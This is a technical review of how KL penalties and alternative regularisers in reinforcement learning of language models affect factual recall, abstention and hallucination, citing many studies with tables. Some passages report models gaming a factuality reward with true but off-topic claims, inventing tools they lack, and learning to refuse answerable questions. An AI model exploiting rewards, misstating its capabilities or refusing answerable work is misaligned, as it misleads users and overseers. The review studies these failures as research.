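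According to the formula for the optimal policy, a KL coefficient (β) of 0.001 could do little to preserve refusals. Suppose that, on a solvable training problem, the reference model answers correctly 10% of the time, refuses 30% of the time and is wrong the other 60% of the time. At β = 0.1, the optimal policy would almost never refuse. To keep even half of the refusals, β would have to be about 0.42, more than 400 times the value used. Losing these refusals is desirable on a solvable problem. The harm comes when the model also learns to answer impossible problems, where the penalty was never applied.

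The high SelfAware scores do not show that the models learned to recognise what they don't know, because every SelfAware question is unanswerable and a model that refused all factual questions would score 100%. Song and colleagues tested answerable questions only in maths, where the loss of accuracy was usually small but reached 10 points on one competition. A manual check found that about 13% of the supposedly impossible problems were not valid, and some of these could be solved. Training on the solvable ones teaches a model to refuse questions it could answer.

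### Inventing tools

*The Reasoning Trap* (Yin, Sha and colleagues, 2025) came closer to separating the effects of reasoning from those of reinforcement learning. It measured how often models hallucinated when they lacked the right tool. In one test, the user asks for something that requires a tool, such as a restaurant lookup, and the model has no tools. In the other, the model has only an irrelevant tool. A response counts as a hallucination if the model pretends to use the missing tool, makes up a result or uses the wrong tool.

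Two versions of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct were trained with GRPO on tasks where suitable tools were available. One had to reason before acting, and the other acted directly. Both used the same data, reward and other settings, including a KL penalty toward a frozen reference model.

| Version | Hallucination, no tools | Hallucination, irrelevant tool | Reward on tool tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 34.8% | 54.7% | 0.22 |
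| Trained to act directly | 41.4% | 63.6% | 0.28 |
| Trained to reason, then act | 90.2% | 100.0% | 0.45 |

The penalty can't explain why the two trained versions differ in how much they hallucinate. The version without reasoning also learned less, which explains some of the difference but probably not all of it. Per unit of reward gained, the reasoning version's hallucination rate on the first test rose about twice as much as the other version's.

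A general decline in the model's ability to follow instructions is also an unlikely explanation. The reasoning version scored only 2.6 points lower on IFEval and did better on a separate test of calling tools correctly. DPO on examples of honest refusals lowered its hallucination rate without tools from 90.2% to 55.8%, but also lowered its reward on tool tasks from 0.45 to 0.34.

Yin and colleagues also tested Qwen3 models with reasoning switched on and off. With an irrelevant tool available, Qwen3-8B hallucinated 36.2% of the time without reasoning and 56.8% with it. The weights were the same in both modes, so some of the increase comes from how the model answers rather than from how far training has moved it. The difference was smaller for Qwen3-32B, which hallucinated 46.6% of the time without reasoning and 50.7% with it.

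Hallucination rates rose in reasoning models from both DeepSeek, which kept a KL penalty, and Moonshot, which did not. Without tools, DeepSeek-V3 hallucinated 10.8% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 17.6%. Moonshot's Kimi K2 went from 1.0% in its ordinary version to 4.4% in its reasoning version. The two model families differ in too many ways for this comparison to suggest that the penalty does harm, but it also doesn't support the idea that the lack of a penalty caused the rise.

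Training on maths alone also made the model invent more tools. Its internal representations of maths problems stayed very similar to the original model's, while its representations of tool requests changed much more. A penalty computed only on maths prompts would not have measured the change in tool requests. In the model trained on tool tasks, however, both kinds of representation changed by similar amounts.

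A model that invents a tool is making a false claim about what it can do, which is weak evidence about whether it remembers dates or capitals. None of these experiments compared training with and without a KL penalty.

### Memorising falsehoods from rewarded reasoning

Atmakuru and Goyal did make that comparison, in a 2026 study of how models learn their own mistakes. Suppose a model is asked for the world's highest mountain. Its reasoning includes the false statement that Mount Everest is in Arizona, then corrects it, and the final answer is right. Rewarding the final answer reinforces every token in the response, including the false statement.

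They trained six models from the Qwen3 and OLMo families with GRPO, using no KL penalty in the main experiments. There were two sets of questions:

- For QuALITY, a set of questions about stories and articles, the models first learned the texts through further pretraining, then went through SFT and reinforcement learning. They had to answer without seeing the text.
- For TriviaQA, reinforcement learning started from the models' released, fully trained versions.

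For each training question that the model sometimes got right and sometimes wrong, the researchers took one correct response and extracted a false statement from its reasoning. They turned the statement into a multiple-choice question with the falsehood and three other options, then tested checkpoints saved during training. The memorisation score for a false statement h is

$$m(h)=\frac{1}{T-p}\sum_{j=p+1}^{T}a(M_j,h)\;-\;a(M_p,h)$$

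where M_p is the last checkpoint before training on the response, T is the final checkpoint, and a is 1 if the model chooses the falsehood and 0 otherwise. A positive average means that models chose the falsehoods more often after training had rewarded them. For comparison, the researchers extracted false statements from responses to questions that the models never trained on.

Across all models and both datasets, the average score was 4.83 percentage points for rewarded falsehoods and 0.17 for the comparison set. The probability of writing the false statements also rose sharply after the relevant update, so the effect was not limited to multiple-choice tests. Most of the increase remained after a second pass through the data.

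The model learned mistakes even when it corrected them in its reasoning. On TriviaQA, the scores for statements it later retracted were within 0.18 points of the scores for statements it did not retract. This makes sense if the reward reinforces the false sentence and the correction separately, so that a later question about the same subject might elicit either one.

Models memorised falsehoods most strongly on hard questions, probably because of how GRPO scales rewards. A correct response gets a standardised reward of 2.65 if it is the only correct one of eight, but 0.38 if seven are correct. GRPO therefore reinforces any falsehood in that response seven times as strongly in the first case.

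The options in the multiple-choice test usually didn't include the true answer, which appeared in only 39 of 200 sampled TriviaQA items. On those 39, the model chose the truth 27 times before training and 15 times after, and it chose the falsehood 8 times before and 14 times after. When the researchers added "None of the above" as an option, models became 7.23 points less likely to choose it after the falsehood had earned a reward. Both results suggest that the falsehoods displaced better answers, though the first comes from very few questions.

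There is also some doubt about the cause because the statements in the comparison set differ from the rewarded ones in two ways. They earned no reward, and they came from questions the models were not trained on. A closer comparison would use false statements from unrewarded responses to the same training questions.

Accuracy on separate test questions rose during the same training, by an average of 8.9 points on QuALITY and 3.2 on TriviaQA over two passes. A model can therefore get better at answering questions while absorbing false statements related to them, and an ordinary accuracy score would show only the improvement.

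### What the KL ablation can rule out

Atmakuru and Goyal repeated the QuALITY experiment with β = 0.001, a common setting for GRPO and the one DeepSeek used. The table shows each model's average memorisation score, in percentage points, and the relative change with the penalty.

| Model | No penalty | β = 0.001 | Relative change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 5.85 | 5.13 | −12% |
| Qwen3-8B | 6.14 | 5.34 | −13% |
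| Qwen3-14B | 5.52 | 5.01 | −9% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 4.44 | 4.58 | +3% |
| Olmo-3-7B-Think | 5.11 | 4.61 | −10% |
| OLMoE-1B-7B | 6.88 | 6.15 | −11% |
| Average | 5.66 | 5.14 | −9% |

On average, the penalty lowered the score by only 0.52 points. Five of the six models improved by similar amounts, so the small benefit is probably real. But restoring the penalty at this strength would leave most of the memorisation in place. The QuALITY models had only recently learned the stories, and the test was not repeated on TriviaQA because of the cost of finding and checking false statements there. It is therefore still unclear how the penalty affects facts learned in ordinary pretraining.

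The result does not rule out a larger benefit from a stronger penalty. Suppose the tokens of a false statement have become ten times as likely as under the reference model. With k₃ in the loss, the usual choice in GRPO, the penalty pushes each token's probability down with a strength of 0.9β, which is 0.0009 at β = 0.001. If the statement appears in the only correct response in a group of eight, the standardised reward pushes each token's probability up with a strength of 2.65, almost 3,000 times that of the penalty. Even at β = 0.05, the reward's push would be about 59 times as strong as the penalty's.

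Timing also limited the penalty in this experiment. The main scores cover a single pass through the data, in which each question came up once. The penalty on a question could respond to changes from earlier updates, but the trainer did not return to that question after rewarding the falsehood. Only penalties on other questions could correct it later, and only indirectly. A larger β might therefore help less than its size suggests unless training revisits the same questions or applies the penalty to a separate set of factual questions.

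There is some evidence that a KL coefficient (β) of 0.01 behaves differently from 0.001. In *Echo Chamber*, Zhao, Meterez and colleagues (2025) pretrained small models on maths solutions in several formats, then trained them using PPO with a reward for correct answers. A 150-million-parameter model soon wrote almost everything in one format when β was 0.001. With β at 0.01, it still wrote some solutions in a second format and reached about the same accuracy.

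The stronger penalty also preserved the range of problems the model could solve. The share of problems it solved at least once in 64 attempts stayed stable at β = 0.01 but fell slightly late in training at β = 0.001. If the same held for facts, a tenfold increase in β might preserve some answers a model gives only occasionally. But Zhao and colleagues studied solution formats in very small maths models, and a penalty that preserves less common outputs can preserve false ones too.

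## What protects factual accuracy better than a uniform KL penalty?

An ordinary KL penalty discourages a model from dropping a false answer just as much as from dropping an equally likely true one, and it applies only to the training prompts. Several methods are more selective. Some preserve the answers the model already gets right, or the relative probabilities of those answers, and another moves the weights part of the way back to their old values. Others reward true statements and leave the old behaviour mostly free to change. Only the methods that reward true statements have been tested extensively on factual questions, and much of their improvement comes from the model declining to answer.

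### Rehearsing correct answers

Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *The Choice of Divergence*, penalise divergence only on prompts the model already answers reliably. Before training, the model answers each prompt eight times. If it is right nearly every time, the prompt and a correct response are stored in a rehearsal set. The loss on this set is the forward KL or JS divergence from the reference model, computed on the stored responses. The model trains on the remaining prompts with reward alone.

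As with the pretraining text in PPO-ptx, minimising forward KL on stored responses amounts to training on them, so this is in effect SFT on the model's own correct answers. The trainer can delete the reference model once it has written them. Unlike reverse KL, the loss still acts on an answer that the policy has stopped giving. (Chi-squared regularisation also changes the divergence, but its purpose is to limit how much an unlikely response can gain.)

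In one experiment, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct was trained to write database queries in SQL and then tested on six maths tests. The maths column gives the average share of problems it solved at least once in 8 to 64 attempts.

| Penalty during SQL training | SQL accuracy, one attempt | Maths problems solved |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 42.4% | 60.4% |
| None (GRPO) | 58.5% | 52.4% |
| None (DAPO) | 60.0% | 52.6% |
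| Reverse KL | 60.0% | 48.5% |
| Forward KL on mastered prompts | 60.4% | 61.0% |
| JS divergence on mastered prompts | 62.8% | 60.2% |

Rehearsing SQL answers was enough to preserve maths accuracy, while reverse KL preserved it less well than no penalty. The direction of the KL may be only part of the reason. If the reverse-KL run penalised every prompt, as is usual, the choice of prompts could explain some of the lost accuracy. The reverse-KL coefficient was also only 0.01, because values above 0.02 made the model learn less than it did under DAPO.

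The choice of rehearsal prompts mattered. The strictest rule selected only prompts with eight correct answers out of eight. Only 8% of the SQL prompts qualified, yet the model still beat GRPO and DAPO on every SQL measure. Using all the prompts for both rehearsal and reward preserved the widest range of solutions but lowered one-attempt SQL accuracy to 57.4%, below GRPO's.

Li and colleagues did not test factual recall. The closest evidence comes from Kaplan and colleagues' experiment, where applying forward KL to some known facts also protected others. But a rule that includes only facts the model recalls in all eight attempts would leave out most of the facts at greatest risk. A fact the model recalls 90% of the time has a 0.43 probability of passing, and one it recalls half the time has a 0.004 probability.

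Forward KL can also leave substantial probability on responses with low rewards when it covers every response, as *Whatever Remains Must Be True* (2025) notes. On a question about a common misconception, the model may therefore keep giving the false answer. Storing only correct responses avoids this, provided the checker identifies them accurately.

### Constraining only the correct answers

Correctness-conditioned KL (CoKL), the method in *Toward Plasticity-Preserving KL Regularization for Capability Retention in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, narrows the constraint further. Let q be the reference model's probability of a correct response and Z the policy's. A plus or minus sign marks each model's distribution within the correct or incorrect responses. Forward KL then splits into three parts:

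$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}}\|\pi)=\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,Z)+q\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}}^{+}\|\pi^{+})+(1-q)\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}}^{-}\|\pi^{-})$$

KL(q‖Z) compares two distributions with only two outcomes, correct and incorrect, so it penalises any change in accuracy, including an improvement. The last term preserves the mix of errors. CoKL drops both terms and penalises only KL(π_ref⁺‖π⁺), the change in proportions among correct responses.

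The paper proves that an ordinary KL penalty leaves a gap in correctness whenever the reference model is imperfect. Suppose correct responses earn 1 and all others 0. Equally rewarded responses keep their reference odds, so only Z remains to choose. With reverse KL, the trainer maximises Z − β KL(Z‖q). Setting the derivative to zero gives

$$\ln\frac{Z}{1-Z}=\ln\frac{q}{1-q}+\frac1\beta$$

which is the log-odds rule for a reward difference of 1. With forward KL, the same step gives

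$$1+\beta\Big(\frac{q}{Z}-\frac{1-q}{1-Z}\Big)=0,\qquad Z=\frac{1-\beta+\sqrt{(1-\beta)^2+4\beta q}}{2}$$

Both solutions are below 1 for any β above zero. CoKL's best policy has Z = 1 because CoKL doesn't penalize moving probability from incorrect to correct responses. The table shows the gap for a fairly well-known fact and an obscure one.

| Correct under the reference | β | Best policy, reverse KL | Best policy, forward KL | Best policy, CoKL |
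|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.1 | 99.997% | 96.2% | 100% |
| 60% | 1 | 80.3% | 77.5% | 100% |
| 1% | 0.1 | 99.6% | 90.1% | 100% |
| 1% | 1 | 2.7% | 10.0% | 100% |

If the reward identifies correct answers perfectly, reverse KL's gap is negligible at the small values of β common in RLVR. The proof is a stronger argument against a large β, or against forward KL over all responses, than against the usual penalty.

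The researchers tested retention by training Qwen3 models on maths and then on chat. They scaled the maths scores so that 100 means no drop during chat training and 0 means the same drop as training without a penalty.

| Penalty during chat training | 0.6B | 1.7B | 4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reverse KL, all responses | 68 | 26 | −340 |
| Forward KL, all responses | 71 | 73 | 45 |
| Forward KL, correct responses only | 74 | 73 | 43 |
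| CoKL | 72 | 75 | 46 |

The largest difference is between forward and reverse KL. CoKL retained about as much maths as the other forward-KL methods, and its advantage came mainly from learning chat better in the two smaller models. CoKL needs a checker, stored reference responses and fresh responses to the protected prompts.

CoKL can fail to protect factual accuracy when the reward and the penalty cover different prompts. The proof assumes that they cover the same prompts, but in the experiment the reward was for chat, while the penalty needed responses that a checker could mark as correct. In that setup, nothing rewards accuracy on the protected prompts, and CoKL ignores the total probability of a correct answer. Suppose the reference model gives a treaty's date in two wordings, with probabilities 0.40 and 0.20. If training cuts these to 0.04 and 0.02, CoKL is still zero, even though the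 total probability of giving the date has fallen from 0.60 to 0.06.

Forward KL on correct responses adds −ln Z to the CoKL penalty, raising it from 0.51 to 2.81 in this case, so forward KL looks safer for questions with one right answer. The practical version of CoKL has a partial safeguard, because it reverts to this rehearsal loss for a prompt when none of the policy's sampled responses is correct. Adding an explicit penalty for lost accuracy did not consistently improve retention. The researchers did not test factual recall, though, and that result may not carry over to facts, because a maths problem has many correct solutions and a date has only one.

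### Averaging the weights

*Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF* combined the models from before and after RLHF. If θ₀ and θ are their weights, the averaged model has weights

$$(1-\alpha)\,\theta_0+\alpha\,\theta$$

with α between 0 and 1. This needs no further training, and a trainer can try many values of α on a finished model. In experiments with OpenLLaMA-3B, averaging gave a better trade-off between reward and benchmark scores than nearly all the alternatives. These included early stopping, penalties on changes to the weights, training only a small set of added weights, and keeping the model's outputs close to the SFT model's. As mentioned earlier, it also beat PPO runs with larger KL penalties.

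Averaging did better than replaying pretraining text (the approach behind PPO-ptx) on two of three groups of benchmarks. The researchers replayed up to four times as much text as they used for RLHF, but that was only about 0.01% of the pretraining data, so it would contain few obscure facts.

A refined version of the method gives three groups of layers different values of α. On Zephyr-7B-β, a model trained with DPO, this raised reading comprehension from 37.5 to 38.9 and common-sense accuracy from 66.3% to 66.6%. Its win rate against GPT-4 also rose, from 8.1% to 9.3%.

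The benchmarks covered reading, translation and common sense. They included some school science questions that require factual knowledge, but none of the tests targeted rare facts. Averaging the two models' weights could plausibly help, because it shrinks the whole change in each weight matrix, and Palit and colleagues restored many lost facts by removing the strongest direction from that change. However, averaging the weights does not average the models' answers, so it does not guarantee that the resulting model will get any particular date right.

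### Rewarding accuracy and relevance

Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, put accuracy in the reward. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to write out its reasoning and then give a long answer, first with SFT on its own most accurate responses and then with GRPO. The reward for an answer with T claims, of which F have support from web documents, was

$$\frac{F}{T+1}+\lambda\ln(1+F)+\mu\,\mathbf 1[\text{better than the reference model's answer}]$$

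The first term rewards accuracy, the second rewards detail, and the third uses another model to judge overall quality and relevance. The table gives averages over six sets of questions, including biographies. The win rate is the share of comparisons in which GPT-4o preferred the trained model's answer to the original model's.

| Reward | Claims supported | True claims per answer | False claims per answer | Win rate |
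|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 45.0% | 23.5 | 22.1 | 50.0% |
| Accuracy only | 69.7% | 30.0 | 10.1 | 43.5% |
| Accuracy and detail | 74.5% | 38.3 | 10.5 | 36.9% |
| Accuracy and relevance | 68.1% | 29.0 | 10.8 | 54.4% |
| All three (λ = 0.01) | 67.1% | 32.8 | 12.8 | 51.8% |

Whenever the reward left out relevance, the model exploited it with correct but off-topic statements. In an early experiment, a question about the immigration lawyer Leon Wildes led the model to generate a statement that he was an immigration attorney, followed by correct facts about immigration law. Rewarding accuracy and detail but not relevance produced the highest share of supported claims and the least useful answers.

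With the relevance term, false claims fell by half while true ones rose by 23%, so shorter answers don't explain the improvement. DPO on pairs chosen for accuracy reached almost the same share of supported claims, 67.8%, but its win rate was only 37.8%. On biographies, the relevance term raised the share of supported claims from 25.9% to 47.1% and the number of true claims from 10.3 to 14.8. These gains don't necessarily mean the model stored more knowledge, because the trained model reasoned before answering and the original did not, and reasoning alone can help a model recall facts.

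Chen, Kulikov and colleagues did not report forced-answer accuracy or separate common facts from rare ones. Their method also takes a lot of compute. Even after cutting the time to check a response from two minutes to under five seconds, they ran fact-checking models on 32 GPUs, alongside 40 for training and generation. *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* (2025) made checking faster by preparing checklists of facts in advance. After 20 hours of preparation, its reward took 127 seconds per training step, compared with 1,056 for FActScore.

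### Teaching a model when to abstain

Three methods for short answers make abstention an explicit choice.

- *KnowRL*, by Ren, Qiao and colleagues (2025), uses GRPO with β = 0.001. A correct answer earns 2, a refusal 1 and a wrong answer −1. Like Li and Ng's method, it also rewards reasoning that agrees with reference documents.
- Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning*, removed the KL penalty. On short questions, a correct answer earned 1, a refusal 0.1 and a wrong answer 0. On long ones, the main reward depended on every claim having support.
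- VeriFY, from Altinisik, Fatehkia and colleagues (2026), in *Do I Really Know?*, uses SFT. The model learns to answer, ask itself a related question, answer that, answer the original question again, and abstain if its two answers disagree.

The table shows results before and after training. The last column is whatever remains after correct and false answers.

| Method and model | Test | Correct | False | Declined |
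|---|---|---|---|---|
| KnowRL, R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | SimpleQA | 1.7% → 1.7% | 78.0% → 57.7% | 20.3% → 40.7% |
| Wang and colleagues, Qwen3-4B | SimpleQA | 2.7% → 1.8% | 70.6% → 13.0% | 26.7% → 85.2% |
| Wang and colleagues, Qwen3-4B | TriviaQA | 33.7% → 45.4% | 65.9% → 28.9% | 0.4% → 25.7% |
| VeriFY, Gemma-2-9B | TriviaQA | 77.0% → 74.7% | 22.0% → 10.0% | 0.9% → 15.3% |

On SimpleQA, the hardest of these tests, neither method increased the number of correct answers. KnowRL's model got five of 300 right before and after training. Starting with so few correct answers also leaves little room to measure a loss.

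Most of KnowRL's improvement came from the reward for the final answer. With that reward but no fact-checking of the reasoning, 60.7% of responses were false, compared with 80.7% with fact-checking but no answer reward. Using both lowered the rate to 57.7%, a further gain small enough to be noise with 300 questions.

The reward for refusing was essential. A guess with probability p of being right earns 3p − 1 on average, so refusing earns more when p is below two thirds. When Ren and colleagues changed the refusal reward to −1, guessing always earned at least as much on average as refusing, and the final share of false answers was 78.7%. Refusals rose early in that run, then fell as the model learned to guess.

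Under the rewards that Wang and colleagues used, guessing has a higher expected reward than declining to answer whenever p exceeds 0.1. This helps explain why their model declined most SimpleQA questions but answered most TriviaQA questions. The model also gained 12 points on TriviaQA, so recall can improve without a KL penalty, at least on the kind of question used in training. In another model they tracked, false answers fell quickly during training, and correct answers rose substantially only later.

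In biographies, Qwen3-4B's claims fell from 16.6 to 8.0 per answer, but the share that were true rose from 28.7% to 75.7%. The number of true claims per answer therefore rose from about 4.8 to 6.1, even though the model declined roughly 30% of the requests. On LongFact, whose questions the model already answered accurately, the number of true claims fell from about 20 to 14.

Refusal depended on the prompt. Wang and colleagues trained a model on prompts, half of which included an instruction to say "I don't know." When they tested it without that instruction, it did not decline any of the unanswerable questions.

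VeriFY lost few correct answers. Training Gemma-2-9B to decline questions it had previously got wrong produced fewer false answers than VeriFY (6.9% compared with 10.0%), but lowered correct answers to 64.3%. VeriFY excludes false answers from the training loss so that the model does not learn to repeat them. In the Gemma-2-9B tests, however, including them in the loss produced fewer false answers (6.6%) and fewer correct ones (70.5%), so excluding them mainly made the model more willing to answer.

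The behaviour partly carried over to new questions. After training on TriviaQA alone, a version of Gemma-2-9B that excluded only the false stages raised the accuracy of its attempted answers on HotpotQA from 44.2% to 56.0%. But it declined about 19% of the questions it could have answered correctly. The method requires labelled questions, a larger model to write the checks, and extra text for every answer. Training on examples from a different model family produced almost no abstention, for the same reason that SFT works better when its examples match what a model knows. *Fanar 2.0* (2026) describes adding this kind of self-checking to the training of an Arabic model.

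TriviaQA and SimpleQA test recall, but none of the three studies grouped facts by rarity or reported accuracy when the models had to answer every question. We therefore can't tell how many of the declined questions the models could still have answered.

### Why factual rewards usually keep a KL term

KnowRL keeps a KL term, and so do Chen, Kulikov and colleagues. *Only Say What You Know* (2026) describes the same penalised objective for the two earlier methods it uses as baselines, including the binary factual reward. One reason to keep the term is probably convenience, since GRPO's original objective includes it. A better reason is that a fact-checker can give full marks to an answer nobody would want.

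Suppose the reference model writes detailed answers 90% of the time and brief ones 10% of the time. Only 20% of the detailed answers are free of errors, compared with 80% of the brief ones. An error-free answer gets a reward of 1, and any other answer gets 0. If training can change the model's style but not its knowledge, brief answers get 0.6 more reward on average. By the log-odds rule, the best policy still writes detailed answers 55% of the time at β = 0.3, but only 2% of the time at β = 0.1 and practically never at β = 0.001. Adding 0.4 to the reward for detailed answers would bring their share back to 55% at β = 0.1.

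In this role, the penalty preserves the form of the answers while the reward changes how many of them are true. The β comparison for the binary reward fits this account, because the weaker penalty led to short, uninformative answers. But the penalty alone isn't enough to stop a model from exploiting the reward. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues included a KL term in their objective, and their model still drifted into irrelevant facts until they rewarded relevance.

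The KL penalty may also be unnecessary at commonly used strengths. When Ren and colleagues trained a model with KnowRL using GRPO, 57.7% of its SimpleQA answers were false, compared with 59.3% when they used DAPO instead and 61.3% with Dr. GRPO. DAPO and Dr. GRPO normally omit the KL penalty. If these runs did too, a penalty of β = 0.001 contributed little to the reduction in false answers.
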